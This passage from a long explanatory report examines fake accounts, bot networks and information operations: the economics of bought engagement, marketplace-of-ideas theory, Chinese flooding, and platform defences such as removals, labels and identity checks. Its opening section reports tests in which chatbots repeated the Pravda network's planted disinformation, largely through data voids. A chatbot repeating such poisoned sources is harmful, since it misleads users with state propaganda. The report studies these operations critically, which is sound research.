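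Tests of how often chatbots repeat the Pravda network's disinformation have produced very different results. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers. Later that year Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, while 8% referred to the network's websites, sometimes to debunk them.

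The two tests used different questions and different versions of the chatbots. NewsGuard also phrased some of its questions to assume that the false story was true, or to imitate somebody trying to produce propaganda, so its 33% isn't the failure rate an ordinary user would encounter. Alyukov and colleagues argue that the failures came mainly from "data voids", subjects on which a search turns up few reliable pages. If only the Pravda network has written about an invented Ukrainian scandal, a chatbot that searches for it will find only the network's articles. On this account, the network can succeed on obscure questions without corrupting a model, and still have almost no influence on common ones, where its articles compete with thousands of better sources.

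The sites' low traffic is also weaker evidence of intent than it seems, because ordinary propaganda sites often have few readers too. The Social Design Agency's leaked files are better evidence that at least one Russian contractor wanted to influence AI systems. Measuring the effect on the public would require knowing how many people have asked a chatbot about one of these stories and believed a false answer, and nobody has established that.

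### Automated accounts that speak for real people

Language models also make automation a less reliable sign of deception. Suppose a woman who speaks little English wants to object to a plan to close her local library. She tells an AI assistant what she thinks, and it writes a comment in English, posts it under her name and answers a councillor's question while she is at work. Software did all the writing and posting, so the account is a bot in the wide sense, but the opinion is hers and readers are not misled about that.

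Schroeder and colleagues accept that personal AI could help people who lack time or fluency take part in public debate, provided that it discloses what it is and doesn't impersonate anyone. But a detector that looked for AI-written text would flag these people's comments along with a covert operation's. If fifty neighbours used the same assistant, their comments might also be similar enough to look coordinated.

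Cases are harder when the assistant does more than express an existing opinion. It might suggest an objection that the woman hadn't thought of, or a campaign group might supply the assistant and its instructions, as in the "cyborg propaganda" that Kunst and colleagues describe. Her name would still be genuine, but a councillor who counted fifty comments as fifty independent judgements could be badly misled. To find out, the councillor would have to ask who started the campaign and whether the neighbours agreed with what went out in their names, because knowing that software wrote the comments wouldn't answer either question.

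## What do false voices do to a marketplace of ideas?

An information operation can make public debate worse even if it changes no votes. Whether it does depends on what public debate is for. The best-known answer in English-speaking countries is the marketplace of ideas, in which opinions compete for acceptance.

### The argument and its premises

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for open debate in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that on any matter that isn't self-evident, 99 people in 100 are "totally incapable of judging". He thought people still hold a fair number of sensible opinions because they can correct their mistakes through experience and discussion, as long as somebody is free to point the mistakes out. Suppressing a true opinion therefore denies people the chance to correct an error, while suppressing a false one denies them the "clearer perception" of the truth that comes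 from having to defend it.

Sixty years later, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes brought a similar argument into American law. Jacob Abrams and several other Russian immigrants handed out leaflets attacking President Wilson for sending troops to Russia, and a court sentenced them to twenty years in prison. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions. In his dissent, which the National Constitution Center's *Abrams v. United States* reproduces at length, Holmes defended "free trade in ideas" and wrote that the best test of truth is a thought's power "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market".

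Neither Mill nor Holmes promised that truth would win, so a popular lie doesn't refute either of them. Mill called the belief that truth always triumphs over persecution one of the "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat. Steven Shiffrin's encyclopedia entry, *Marketplace of Ideas*, points out that Holmes didn't even claim that truth usually emerges, only that no other test is better.

Broken into premises, the argument goes roughly like this:

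1. Many speakers, with many different views, can take part.
2. They speak independently, so agreement among them is some evidence for a view.
3. Listeners can judge who is speaking, how much support a view has, and how good the reasons for it are.
4. Under these conditions, open argument tends to improve people's opinions.

Mill and Holmes didn't set out this list, and they left the independence of speakers mostly unstated. A small calculation shows why independence matters. Suppose nine people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. The majority will be right about 73% of the time if they judge independently, but if one person runs all nine accounts, the apparent majority will be right at most 60% of the time.

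Now suppose the nine people are real and independent, but four fake accounts join them and always give the wrong answer. A reader who goes with the majority of the 13 accounts will be right only 23% of the time, because at least seven of the nine real people must be right to form a correct majority. In a crowd of 900 real people, it would take about 180 fakes to cancel out the correct majority. Schroeder and colleagues describe this problem when they warn that people will overestimate how much they can learn from an artificial consensus.

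The argument doesn't require speakers to give their names. Holmes called the Abrams leaflets "poor and puny anonymities", yet he thought the defendants had as much right to publish them as the government had to publish the Constitution. Readers of an unsigned leaflet know that they don't know who wrote it and can judge the words, whereas the same message from fifty fake neighbours gives them false evidence about who holds the opinion and how many people share it.

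### Objections older than bots

Critics attacked the marketplace argument long before social media. Ingber (1984), in *The Marketplace of Ideas*, argued that it works only if truth is objective and discoverable, and if people can separate an idea's substance from its packaging. In practice, people's upbringing and social position affect what they find believable, and those with money and access to the mass media are heard most. If reasoning can't settle a disagreement, the winning view reflects "the triumph of power, rather than the triumph of reason". Ingber concluded that the market strongly favours established interests and mainly settles small differences among elites.

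In *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas* (1996), the philosopher Alvin Goldman and the economist James Cox criticised the economics behind the marketplace of ideas. A competitive market is good at giving buyers what they want, but it will give them the truth only if they want it and can recognise it. People who pay for information don't know in advance what they will be told, and may not know afterwards whether it was true. Goldman and Cox cite George Akerlof's analysis of used cars. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they will pay only an average price, so people with good cars stop selling them.

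Joo adds in *The Worst Test of Truth* that free markets in ordinary goods don't reliably produce truth either, so they are a poor argument for leaving speech unregulated. Governments ban fraud in those markets because sellers sometimes lie.

If these objections are right and debate never worked as well as the marketplace argument suggests, the harm from bots should be judged by comparing today's debate with the same flawed debate without fake accounts, rather than with an ideal one. Fake accounts can still do harm by this measure, because people who find it hard to judge an argument will rely more on who else accepts it, and fake accounts give them false evidence of that.

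Mill wrote that the less people trust their own judgement, the more they trust "the world", by which each of them means only the part they meet: "his party, his sect, his church, his class of society". An operator who fills someone's feed with fake members of their party can change what its members seem to think.

### One false vote

"Social proof" is psychologists' term for the tendency to treat other people's approval as evidence. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested it on a news-sharing site similar to Reddit. They gave randomly chosen comments a single false up-vote or down-vote as soon as they appeared, and left the others alone. The experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments. Because the researchers chose the comments at random, differences in quality couldn't explain the results.

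A false up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to up-vote the comment. If 50 of every 1,000 viewers would normally have up-voted a comment, 66 would do so after the false vote. The comments' final ratings were 25% higher on average. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, calls this "path dependence", meaning that early votes affect later ones. Real people cast nearly all the extra votes, so most of the increase would remain even if the platform later deleted the false one.

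False down-votes, by contrast, attracted some further down-votes but more up-votes, as other users tried to correct what looked like an unfair score. On this site, at least, it was easier to make a comment look popular than unpopular.

MIT News reports that the false up-votes snowballed in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about economics, IT or general news, and nobody knows why. Duncan Watts, known for his research on social influence, suggested that the difference between up-votes and down-votes might reflect a generally positive mood on this site.

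The experiment is excellent evidence that a false count can change how people rate something, but weaker evidence about what they believe. Part of the effect arose because a false vote made people more likely to vote at all, and users of the site tended to vote up. People may also up-vote a comment because it is funny or supports their side. The false votes also came when the comments were new, which is when a single vote counts most.

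False counts can also mislead officials about what the public thinks. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. The legal scholar Tim Wu recounts in *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?* that somebody used software and stolen identities to submit comments against the rule in the names of more than 100,000 people. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake, with millions on each side.

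### Flooding as censorship

Wu argues that American free speech law developed when speakers were scarce and listeners had time for them. Today almost anyone can publish, and listeners' attention is scarce. A government that wants to keep people from hearing a critic can therefore leave the critic alone and bury the criticism under other material. Rebecca Tushnet, in a reply to Wu for the Knight First Amendment Institute, writes, "Pamphleteers are buried in the crowd, not arrested." Arresting the critic might even backfire by making more people curious.

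The political scientist Margaret Roberts made a related argument in *Censored* (2018), a book about China. She distinguishes three kinds of censorship: fear, which threatens people with punishment; friction, which makes information slow or awkward to reach; and flooding, which surrounds it with distractions. Friction and flooding work because most people read whatever is easiest to find, though a determined reader can still get to the information.

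The best evidence on flooding comes from an earlier study, *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017). For years, people had believed that the Chinese government paid members of the public 50 cents per post to argue with its critics online. In 2014 an anonymous blogger published emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 468,000 people. King, Pan and Roberts extracted from these emails 43,757 posts that workers had reported to the office as finished assignments.

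Government offices, including the tax and sports bureaus, had produced 99.3% of the posts, and the researchers found no sign that anyone was paid 50 cents or any other amount per post. They also looked for evidence of bots and concluded that people had written every post. They classed about 80% of the posts as cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. The writers almost never argued with anybody. These findings contradicted most of what people had believed about the posts.

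The workers might have reported only their most flattering posts to the office, so King and colleagues also examined 167,977 posts from 498 accounts identified from the emails on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to X. Cheerleading made up a smaller share of these posts, 51%, but argument still made up only 6%.

The posts came in bursts. After deadly riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, in 2013, the district office sent an email about the violence at 5.30 p.m. By 8 p.m. it was reporting hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream". King and colleagues conclude that the government aims to distract people from anything that might lead them to protest. They estimate that it produces about 448 million such posts a year across China.

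The evidence is much better for what the posts said than for why the government wanted them. Only two of the eight largest bursts followed outbreaks of violence, and most of the others coincided with festivals, anniversaries and political meetings. King and colleagues reply that officials fear protests at those times too. They do, but a propaganda office would presumably praise martyrs on Martyrs' Day either way. The national total is also an extrapolation from one district. Of the posts whose location the emails recorded, 53% were comments on government websites, where they were unlikely to bury much criticism.

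Nobody has measured how much the posts caused readers to miss. But if flooding works, it can defeat Mill's argument without silencing or persuading anyone. Everyone remains free to point out a mistake, but the people who made it never see the correction. The Chinese case shows that flooding doesn't require automation. Software reduces the labor needed, so a group without thousands of civil servants can attempt it.

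Another of the Knight First Amendment Institute's replies to Wu argues that these dangers seem so important only because American courts have been successful at preventing ordinary government censorship. That is a fair point about the United States. In China, the government uses flooding in addition to deleting posts and arresting dissidents, and a dissident would probably rather be ignored than imprisoned.

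### Driving speakers out

Harassment works against the first premise, that many speakers can take part. Wu cites the American writer Lindy West, who received so many abusive messages after each controversial column that she eventually left Twitter. West described the intended message as "you are outnumbered". If a few operators run most of the accounts, this is another false count of how many people hold a view, aimed at the person being harassed.

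Wu's American examples are good evidence that mass abuse can drive people away, but they don't establish that bots were responsible for the abuse or show how much fake accounts add to it. The law professor Rosa Brooks received death threats after the website Breitbart described one of her columns as a call for a military coup, and many of the threats probably came from real readers. The same uncertainty about the effect of fake accounts applies to the exiles whom Spamouflage's accounts harass.

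Mill described a similar harm in Victorian England, where he thought social disapproval silenced more people than the law did. Disapproval "kills no one, roots out no opinions", he wrote, but it leads people to hide what they think. Others then don't get to hear those views, and the opinions people still voice look more widely shared than they are.

### Real people mistaken for bots

Fake accounts can also make people distrust genuine ones. In an experiment by Yan and colleagues (*Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots*, 2021), 656 Americans tried to tell bots from people by looking at Twitter profiles. Democrats were more likely to mistake real conservatives for bots, while Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for people. Both mistakes were convenient, since Democrats could dismiss some of their opponents as fake and Republicans could believe they had more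 allies than they did.

Wischnewski and colleagues found something similar the same year in *Disagree? You Must be a Bot!* They asked 151 people to rate 24 Twitter accounts. Participants who knew Twitter well rated accounts they disagreed with as more bot-like than accounts they agreed with, whether the account was a bot or a person. People less familiar with Twitter didn't show this bias, so experience may make people more confident in their suspicions but no more accurate.

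Both experiments told people to look for bots, which may have made them more suspicious than they would be when scrolling through a feed. But people also accuse others of being bots unprompted, as shown by the millions of Twitter replies that Assenmacher and colleagues collected.

In China, King and colleagues examined 128 posts by people whom other users had accused of working for the government. About 65% of the posts argued about politics or taunted foreign countries, and only 5% were cheerleading. The government's real posts were almost the reverse, with mostly cheerleading and little argument. Users were therefore wrong to treat argumentative loyalty as a sign that someone worked for the government. The people they accused included a former chief economist of the World Bank, a comedian, and a blogger known for criticising the government.

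Falsely accusing someone of being a bot interferes with the process of correction that Mill described. Suppose a nurse explains online why a rumour about her hospital is wrong, and readers decide that she is a bot. They have seen the correction, but it does them no good. Akerlof's used-car problem could make this worse. If readers can't tell real people from fake ones, they may give every stranger the same low level of trust. The nurse then has less reason to spend an hour writing a careful reply, while a bot operator, who puts almost nothing into each post, carries on.

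Some defenders of free speech think the marketplace argument puts too much emphasis on truth. The American free speech organisation FIRE has published an alternative theory, in which free speech is valuable mainly because it reveals what people really think, including when they are wrong. On this theory, the damage from false voices is even more obvious. An account that poses as a supporter of a policy misrepresents public opinion even if everything it posts is accurate. People who dismiss real voters as Russian bots also fail to learn what those voters think.

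### How much could bots shift opinion?

A simple model helps to show when fake accounts could matter. Put opinions about some proposal on a scale from 0 (completely against) to 1 (completely in favour). Each person gives a weight of 1 − k to their own initial opinion and a weight of k to the average opinion they see online. Bots supply a share b of what everybody sees, and their position, s, never changes. Real people supply the rest. If a is real people's average initial opinion and m is their average once opinions settle down, then

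m = (1 − k)a + k[bs + (1 − b)m]

and solving for m gives

m = [(1 − k)a + kbs] / [1 − k(1 − b)].

Suppose people begin mildly opposed, with an average of 0.4, and the bots are completely in favour. The table gives the final average for different values of k and b.

| Weight given to others (k) | Bots are 0.3% of what people see | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.403 | 0.413 |
| 0.5 | 0.402 | 0.429 | 0.500 |
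| 0.9 | 0.416 | 0.586 | 0.786 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 0.3% column uses the share of political content that deceptive networks supplied to the Facebook users they reached before the 2020 US election. If people give equal weight to their own opinion and everyone else's, bots with that share move the average from 0.400 to 0.402, a change too small for any opinion poll to detect. Bots with 5% of attention move it to 0.429.

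The formula uses the bots' share of what people see, not the number of bots. The result also depends on how much people follow others. With the bots' share fixed at 5%, the final average opinion is 0.403 if people mostly keep their own opinions but 0.586 if they mostly follow others, which is enough to turn opposition into support.

In the bottom row, people give no weight to their initial opinions, so even the smallest group of bots eventually persuades everyone, though this can take a long time. If people update their opinions once a day, the gap between their opinions and the bots' halves about every 14 days when bots have 5% of people's attention, but only every 231 days when they have 0.3%. Few operations could hold people's attention for that long, and most people have opinions of their own.

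The model also gives a rough idea of the effect of distrust. If fear of bots leads people to reduce k from 0.5 to 0.1, bots with 5% of attention will move the average to 0.403 instead of 0.429. But those people will also learn less from others who know more than they do.

The model unrealistically assumes that everyone sees the same mixture of posts, that nobody spots the bots, and that nobody moves away from an opinion because unpleasant accounts are promoting it. A deeper limitation is that the model contains no facts or arguments. Without bots, m therefore always equals a, and discussion brings people's opinions closer together without ever improving the average. The model can estimate how far false voices might push opinion, but not how much they interfere with the correction of mistakes.

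### Two simulations

In more realistic models, each simulated user has particular contacts. *Are social bots a real threat?* (Ross and colleagues, 2019) and *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong and colleagues, 2024) both present models of this kind, but of quite different things.

| | Ross and colleagues | Truong and colleagues |
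|---|---|---|
| What real users decide | Whether to voice the opinion they already hold | Which posts to share |
| What influences them | Whether their contacts seem to agree | Mainly how appealing the posts in their feed are |
| What the fake accounts do | Always support one side | Spread low-quality posts |
| What the researchers measured | Which opinion people voice in public | The average quality of posts in circulation |

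Ross and colleagues based their model on the "spiral of silence", a theory that people keep quiet when they think they are in the minority. Their silence makes the minority look even smaller, so more of its members go quiet. When the simulated network was highly polarised, bots making up 2–4% of the participants could be enough to decide which opinion dominated in about two out of three cases.

This result is less dramatic than it sounds, though people often cite it as proof that a few bots can take over a debate. If the two sides start out equal, each should win about half the time without bots, so winning two times out of three would be a gain of about 17 percentage points. The model also assumes that people can't tell bots from real contacts. The bots change only who speaks up, not anyone's private opinion, so a secret ballot could still go the other way.

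Truong and colleagues simulated users on a network of real Twitter accounts and gave each one a feed of limited length, so every bad post displaced another post. The most effective tactic was infiltration, or getting real users to follow the fake accounts. Flooding the network with appealing but low-quality posts added to the harm. Targeting influential users did less harm than seeking followers more widely, since an operator who concentrates on a few celebrities gives up direct contact with everybody else.

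The simulated users don't check facts or argue, so low-quality posts meet less resistance than they might in reality. The simulation also assumes infiltration, which is the hard part in real life, as the fox8 botnet's small followings show. The worry about AI swarms is largely that they would be better at winning real followers.

In both simulations, as in the simple formula, a fake account matters only to the extent that real people see it and let it influence them. The "2–4%" in the first simulation is a share of participants who already have contacts among real users, so researchers can't apply it to a network of newly registered accounts that nobody follows.

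### Are bots the main problem?

Powerful people may distort debate far more than bots do. In Ross and colleagues' simulation, the single best-connected participant determined the final consensus 60–70% of the time, about as often as the whole group of bots did. In real data, González-Bailón and De Domenico found that verified accounts got far more attention than bots. The Russian operation Storm-1516 also needed influencers to spread its stories. Schroeder and colleagues, who are very worried about fake accounts, still describe domestic politicians and parties as major sources of disinformation.

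Wu's historical example is the Committee on Public Information, which the US government set up during the First World War to promote the war through newspapers, films, posters and speeches. He says it had more than 150,000 employees. It also pressed newspapers to print its material. Wu thinks this campaign probably influenced public debate more than prosecutions of the time such as *Abrams* did, yet the courts never examined it.

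People who hear a president exaggerate know who is speaking, can guess why, and may be able to vote against him, but they can't do any of this when the same claim comes from 500 invented neighbours. A false voice may therefore do more damage per view, even if powerful people do more in total. Politicians can also speak both openly and through fake accounts, as the youth wing of Turkey's governing party did on Twitter.

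A second reply is that automated speech can be useful. *Social Bots* lists bots that share news, disaster information and new research papers, deliver health advice, or help people organise social movements. Ingber notes that courts often justify free speech by its benefit to the audience rather than to the speaker. On that view, an earthquake warning is worth hearing whether or not a person typed it. But bots can also cause harm that their designers didn't intend. *Social Bots* describes an experiment in which simple bots, designed to be politically neutral, began to spread articles from unreliable sources after several months of interacting with other accounts.

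Even a fake persona can make a good argument. Mill praised the Catholic Church for letting a "devil's advocate" argue against making somebody a saint. The advocate doesn't have to believe his case, but everyone at the hearing knows that arguing it is his job. Mill also thought people should hear opposing arguments "from persons who actually believe them", not just second-hand. A troll who invents both the argument and the person making it can still give readers something to think about, but he misleads them about whether anyone believes it.

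Finally, alarm about bots can also do harm. In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (2023), Yan and colleagues found that people already tended to overestimate how common bots were and to think that others were easier to fool than they were themselves. After seeing examples of bots, participants showed both biases more strongly, were less confident that they could recognise a bot, and were more willing to support strict rules.

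Some operators may want this reaction. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that exposing an operation can cause as much confusion as the operation itself, and that false accusations add to the confusion. They also expect that people who stop trusting strangers will look for other signs of credibility, such as verification badges, large followings and existing fame, and that ranking software may favor the same signs. Ordinary users, most of whom never pretended to be anyone else, would then find it harder to be heard.

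## What do fake accounts cost, and what do removals, labels and identity checks achieve?

No platform can stop every fake account. Schroeder and colleagues argue that technical defences should aim to make manipulation harder and more expensive. The price of fake accounts is therefore a useful measure of how well these defences work, but a rough one, because it also depends on demand, competition among sellers and the cost of phone numbers.

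### Buying 30,000 fake supporters

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, has regularly bought fake engagement since 2019 to see what platforms do about it. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports the latest round. In autumn 2025, the researchers opened 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts and ordered reactions from ten sellers. In response, 30,011 fake accounts delivered 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares.

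They report a cost of €252, but they give the same total for a separate test with adverts, so one of the figures may be a mistake. Their ten payments to the sellers came to about $230, which suggests the actual cost was roughly €200. Either way, each reaction cost about a quarter of a cent or less.

They also recorded the price of a fake account, how many of the accounts the platforms had removed after five weeks, and how much of the engagement remained after four weeks. Dividing the price by the share of accounts that survived gives a rough price per surviving account, assuming that accounts on sale last as long as those in the experiment.

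| Platform | Price of a fake account | Accounts removed | Price per surviving account | Engagement remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.8 cents | 22% | 1 cent | 84% |
| X | 1.3 cents | 82% | 7 cents | 43% |
| TikTok | 7.2 cents | 4% | 8 cents | 83% or 68% (the study gives both) |
| Facebook | 8.6 cents | 39% | 14 cents | 79% |
| YouTube | 6.7 cents | 55% | 15 cents | 56% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 cents | 55% | 26 cents | 100% |
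| VKontakte (Russia) | 71.5 cents | 96% | €18 | 70% |

Fake X accounts sell for almost as little as fake Instagram accounts, but X removes so many that each surviving account costs about seven times as much. Removing half of all fake accounts only doubles the cost of each surviving one, while removing 96% multiplies it by 25. Platforms therefore raise the cost most by catching the last few fake accounts, which are also the hardest to tell from real people.

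Deleting an account doesn't necessarily delete its likes. VKontakte removed nearly all the fake accounts but left 70% of their engagement, and Bluesky removed more than half of the accounts but left all of their engagement. Even if a platform deletes a fake like, it can't undo the real ones that followed, as they did in the experiment with false up-votes.

Platforms removed an average of 50% of the accounts, up from 13% in 2024. Sellers delivered about 76% of orders within 72 hours, down from 96%. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues take the slower delivery as a sign of better detection, but sellers may also be spreading out deliveries to make them look more natural.

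Reports from users achieved less. Five days after the researchers reported a sample of the remaining fake accounts, no platform had removed more than a quarter of them, and X had removed 2.5%. TikTok removed the fake activity from the posts that the researchers showed it but left similar activity on other posts.

### Paying for adverts

The researchers also bought ready-made advertising accounts for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and set up their own on X. They spent €130 on campaigns that brought 206,234 views and 200 likes, then €121 on fake comments for the same posts. After 72 hours, the Instagram posts had 340% of the comments ordered, compared with about 25% on X, 21% on YouTube, less than 1% on Facebook and none on TikTok. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues credit TikTok and Facebook with strong resistance to fake comments, but a seller who failed to deliver would have produced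 the same result.

The views may matter more than the comments. €10 buys 156,000 fake views on X, so a view from the advertising campaigns costs about ten times as much. But platforms show adverts to real people, while a fake view can count without anyone watching. That helps explain why the pro-American news sites seem to have replaced fake supporters with paid promotion.

### Who buys this?

Elsewhere, the 30,011 accounts mostly promoted commercial content, such as cryptocurrency scams. Some followed Indian politicians or reposted attacks on the Biden administration, and others spread praise of China's armed forces. This doesn't establish that any politician or government paid for the activity, because a supporter can place an order for a few euros, and sellers may have their bots follow popular pages to look normal.

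Latvia's financial intelligence unit could reliably trace only four of the ten payments, because the other sellers used payment services that mix customers' money. One wallet belonging to an apparently Russian seller had received about $265,000 in 681 payments over 26 months. Its income was high in 2024, when many countries held elections, and fell sharply afterwards. That would fit political demand, but the records don't show what the customers bought.

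### The price of a phone number

Many platforms text a code to a new user's phone, so an operator who wants 1,000 accounts on one platform needs access to 1,000 numbers. Sellers provide these numbers from "SIM farms", which hold thousands of SIM cards. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of passing this check in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms.

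The prices below are averages for the year to July 2025, from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Each is for one text-message verification, not a finished account.

| Country | Average price | Platform | Average price worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | TikTok | $0.11 |
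| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Instagram | $0.10 |

Verifying fake accounts with Japanese or Australian phone numbers is expensive because SIM cards cost more in those countries and buyers have to show photo identification. The numbers also vary in quality. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference comes from virtual numbers, which are cheap but which many platforms now block.

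Strict rules on SIM cards in Japan don't necessarily protect Japanese readers from fake accounts, because an operator can register an X account with a British number for about ten cents and then post in Japanese. On WhatsApp and Telegram, however, a foreign number may expose the operator because other users can see its country code.

This probably explains the pattern the Cambridge team found when it compared prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, but the team found no link with elections on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. Demand from information operations is a plausible cause. Scammers, ordinary campaigners or tighter checks before a vote could also push prices up, and the index doesn't identify the buyers.

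Some governments have begun to restrict the supply of phone numbers for fake accounts. In April 2025 the United Kingdom passed a law against SIM farms, and the Cambridge team suggests using the index to measure the law's effect. Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 sellers had stopped offering Russian numbers, though sellers based in Russia still offer numbers from other countries.

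### Removing accounts

The effect of removing a fake account depends on what its operator loses. Replacing an account used only to "like" posts costs a few cents, but a persona with 25,000 followers may have taken years to build, and a new account under the same name starts with no followers.

Removal probably keeps many operations small without ending them. Spamouflage has lost accounts for years and is still running, mostly with tiny audiences. Most of the data-centre accounts that Clemson found had received no reactions when X suspended them. But neither case shows how many people the accounts would have reached without the removals. A platform could find out by removing some networks immediately and others, chosen at random, a few weeks later, but it would have to defend knowingly leaving covert operations online.

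Bot detectors can flag more people than bots, so automatically removing accounts based on a bot score alone would silence many genuine users. *Investigating coordinated account creation using burst detection and network analysis* found that Twitter accounts created during sudden bursts of registrations were more likely to be bots and to behave alike, but concluded that a creation date isn't enough to justify suspension. It suggested ranking these accounts' posts lower instead. This would harm a genuine user less than suspension, but it is harder to challenge because the user may never find out about it.

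### Slowing down reshares

Operations often depend on real users to spread their posts, as Rally Forge did on Facebook. A platform can make resharing harder by limiting how many people a user can forward something to, or by adding a step.

Small changes can have a large effect because reshares lead to further reshares. Suppose 1,000 people see a post directly, and every 100 viewers bring in another 90 through reshares. The total audience is

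1,000 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − 0.9) = 10,000.

If a limit cuts resharing by a ninth, from 90 to 80, the audience halves to 1,000 / (1 − 0.8) = 5,000.

Some evidence comes from private messaging. In April 2020 WhatsApp stopped users from forwarding a much-forwarded message to more than one chat at a time, and reported a 70% drop in such messages. That figure doesn't show how many of the missing messages were false or came from an information operation. The Facebook experiments that removed reshares from people's feeds included too few exposed volunteers to settle the matter.

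A limit on reshares applies equally to every message, so nobody has to decide which accounts are fake. But it also slows flood warnings and protest announcements, and it most harms people with few followers, who rely on others to share their posts.

### Labels that show a country

On 21 November 2025, X began rolling out "About this account", a page that shows where an account is based, when it joined and how often it has changed its name. Users immediately found accounts with unexpected locations. Axios (2025) reported that several accounts posing as women who supported Trump were based in Thailand, and that a large Ivanka Trump fan page connected through the Nigerian app store.

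The labels are most useful alongside other evidence. Clemson's Darren Linvill had long suspected that Iran ran certain accounts posing as British citizens discussing Scottish independence. Huo (2025) reports that one of them was now labelled "Connected via Iran Android App". Without the earlier work, the label would have shown only that somebody had used an Iranian version of the app. Fortune (2025) noted that no evidence linked the accounts newly revealed as foreign to any state. A man in Thailand who poses as a patriot online may only want advertising money.

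Some of X's location labels were wrong. Hank Green, an American author and YouTuber, appeared to be based in Japan. Travel and virtual private networks can cause errors, and X's head of product, Nikita Bier, told users that an outdated location database had caused some of them, according to Social Media Today. X warns on some accounts that the location may be inaccurate. Sellers of fake accounts also offer to disguise where a user is connecting from, so a professional operation can buy a convincing American label. Readers might then trust its accounts more than they would have without the label.

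Location labels can endanger people who have good reason to hide where they live. Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) warns of privacy violations and transnational repression, in which a government pursues its critics abroad. Even knowing which country an exile lives in may help pursuers find them.

According to Android Central's *X's new 'transparent' location labels for accounts have people questioning everything*, Bier said people had used the feature more than 360 million times. That suggests they were curious, but it doesn't measure whether the labels changed what they believed or shared, and X doesn't appear to have published anything about either. The closest evidence comes from a 2020 experiment on a different sort of label. Jack Nassetta and Kimberly Gross found that telling viewers about RT's government funding could reduce the effect of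 an RT video containing election misinformation, but only if the label was too prominent to miss. X's label is easier to miss because readers see it only if they open an account's profile and look for it.

### Proving that there is a person behind the account

A phone check adds cents to the price of an account, but a fee could add much more. In October 2023, X began charging new users in New Zealand and the Philippines $1 a year to post. That is more than 60 times the current price of a fake X account. At that rate, the 30,011 accounts in the NATO experiment would have needed about $30,000 in fees to deliver a few hundred euros' worth of engagement. But RT, a Russian state broadcaster, would have paid less than $1,000 a year for its bot farm's 968 accounts. X doesn't seem to have published results from the trial.

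A fee would therefore do more to stop cheap spam than to stop governments. It would also exclude people without a bank card and usually give the company a record linking an anonymous account to a name.

"Proof of personhood" is meant to avoid that record. An issuer checks that an applicant is a person who hasn't applied before, for example by scanning their iris, and gives them a digital credential. The person's phone can then prove to a platform that it holds a valid credential that hasn't been used to open an account there, without revealing whose it is.

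Limiting each person to one account would target the false counts that mislead readers. Team Jorge's sales pitch implied about 100 operators for 30,000 profiles. Under that limit, the same staff would have had about 100 profiles, unless they bought or rented other people's credentials. They might well have done so, since DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a Chinese-language wholesaler that advertises TikTok accounts as already identity-verified.

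Paid trolls would also pass an identity check, since each is a real person, and so would supporters who post an organiser's AI-written messages under their own names. A government that issued the credentials could issue them to any number of invented people. People who have no documents, or who don't trust anyone with an eye scan, might be unable to post.

No large platform has yet made such credentials compulsory and published the effect on information operations. An older kind of identity check had discouraging results in South Korea, which from 2007 required large websites to verify the identities of people who posted comments. In 2012 the country's Constitutional Court struck the rule down, finding that it restricted free expression and hadn't clearly reduced illegal posts. South Korea's own intelligence agency secretly posted political comments during some of the years the rule was in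 force, and a state can easily supply its staff with genuine identities.

### Laws that make bots identify themselves

California's bot law took effect in July 2019. It bans using a bot to sell something or influence a vote by misleading someone in California about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. An account counts as a bot only if all, or substantially all, of its actions are not the result of a person. The law puts no duty on platforms, and there is little public evidence that anyone has enforced it against an information operation.

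The European Union's rules are newer and broader. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies that provide interactive AI systems to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list AI bots on social networks among the systems covered.

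A separate duty requires AI generators to put machine-readable marks on what they produce. Amendments that took effect in July gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*), and that deadline has also passed.

Neither law covers the whole range of fake accounts:

| Case | California | EU duty to reveal an AI conversation partner |
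|---|---|---|
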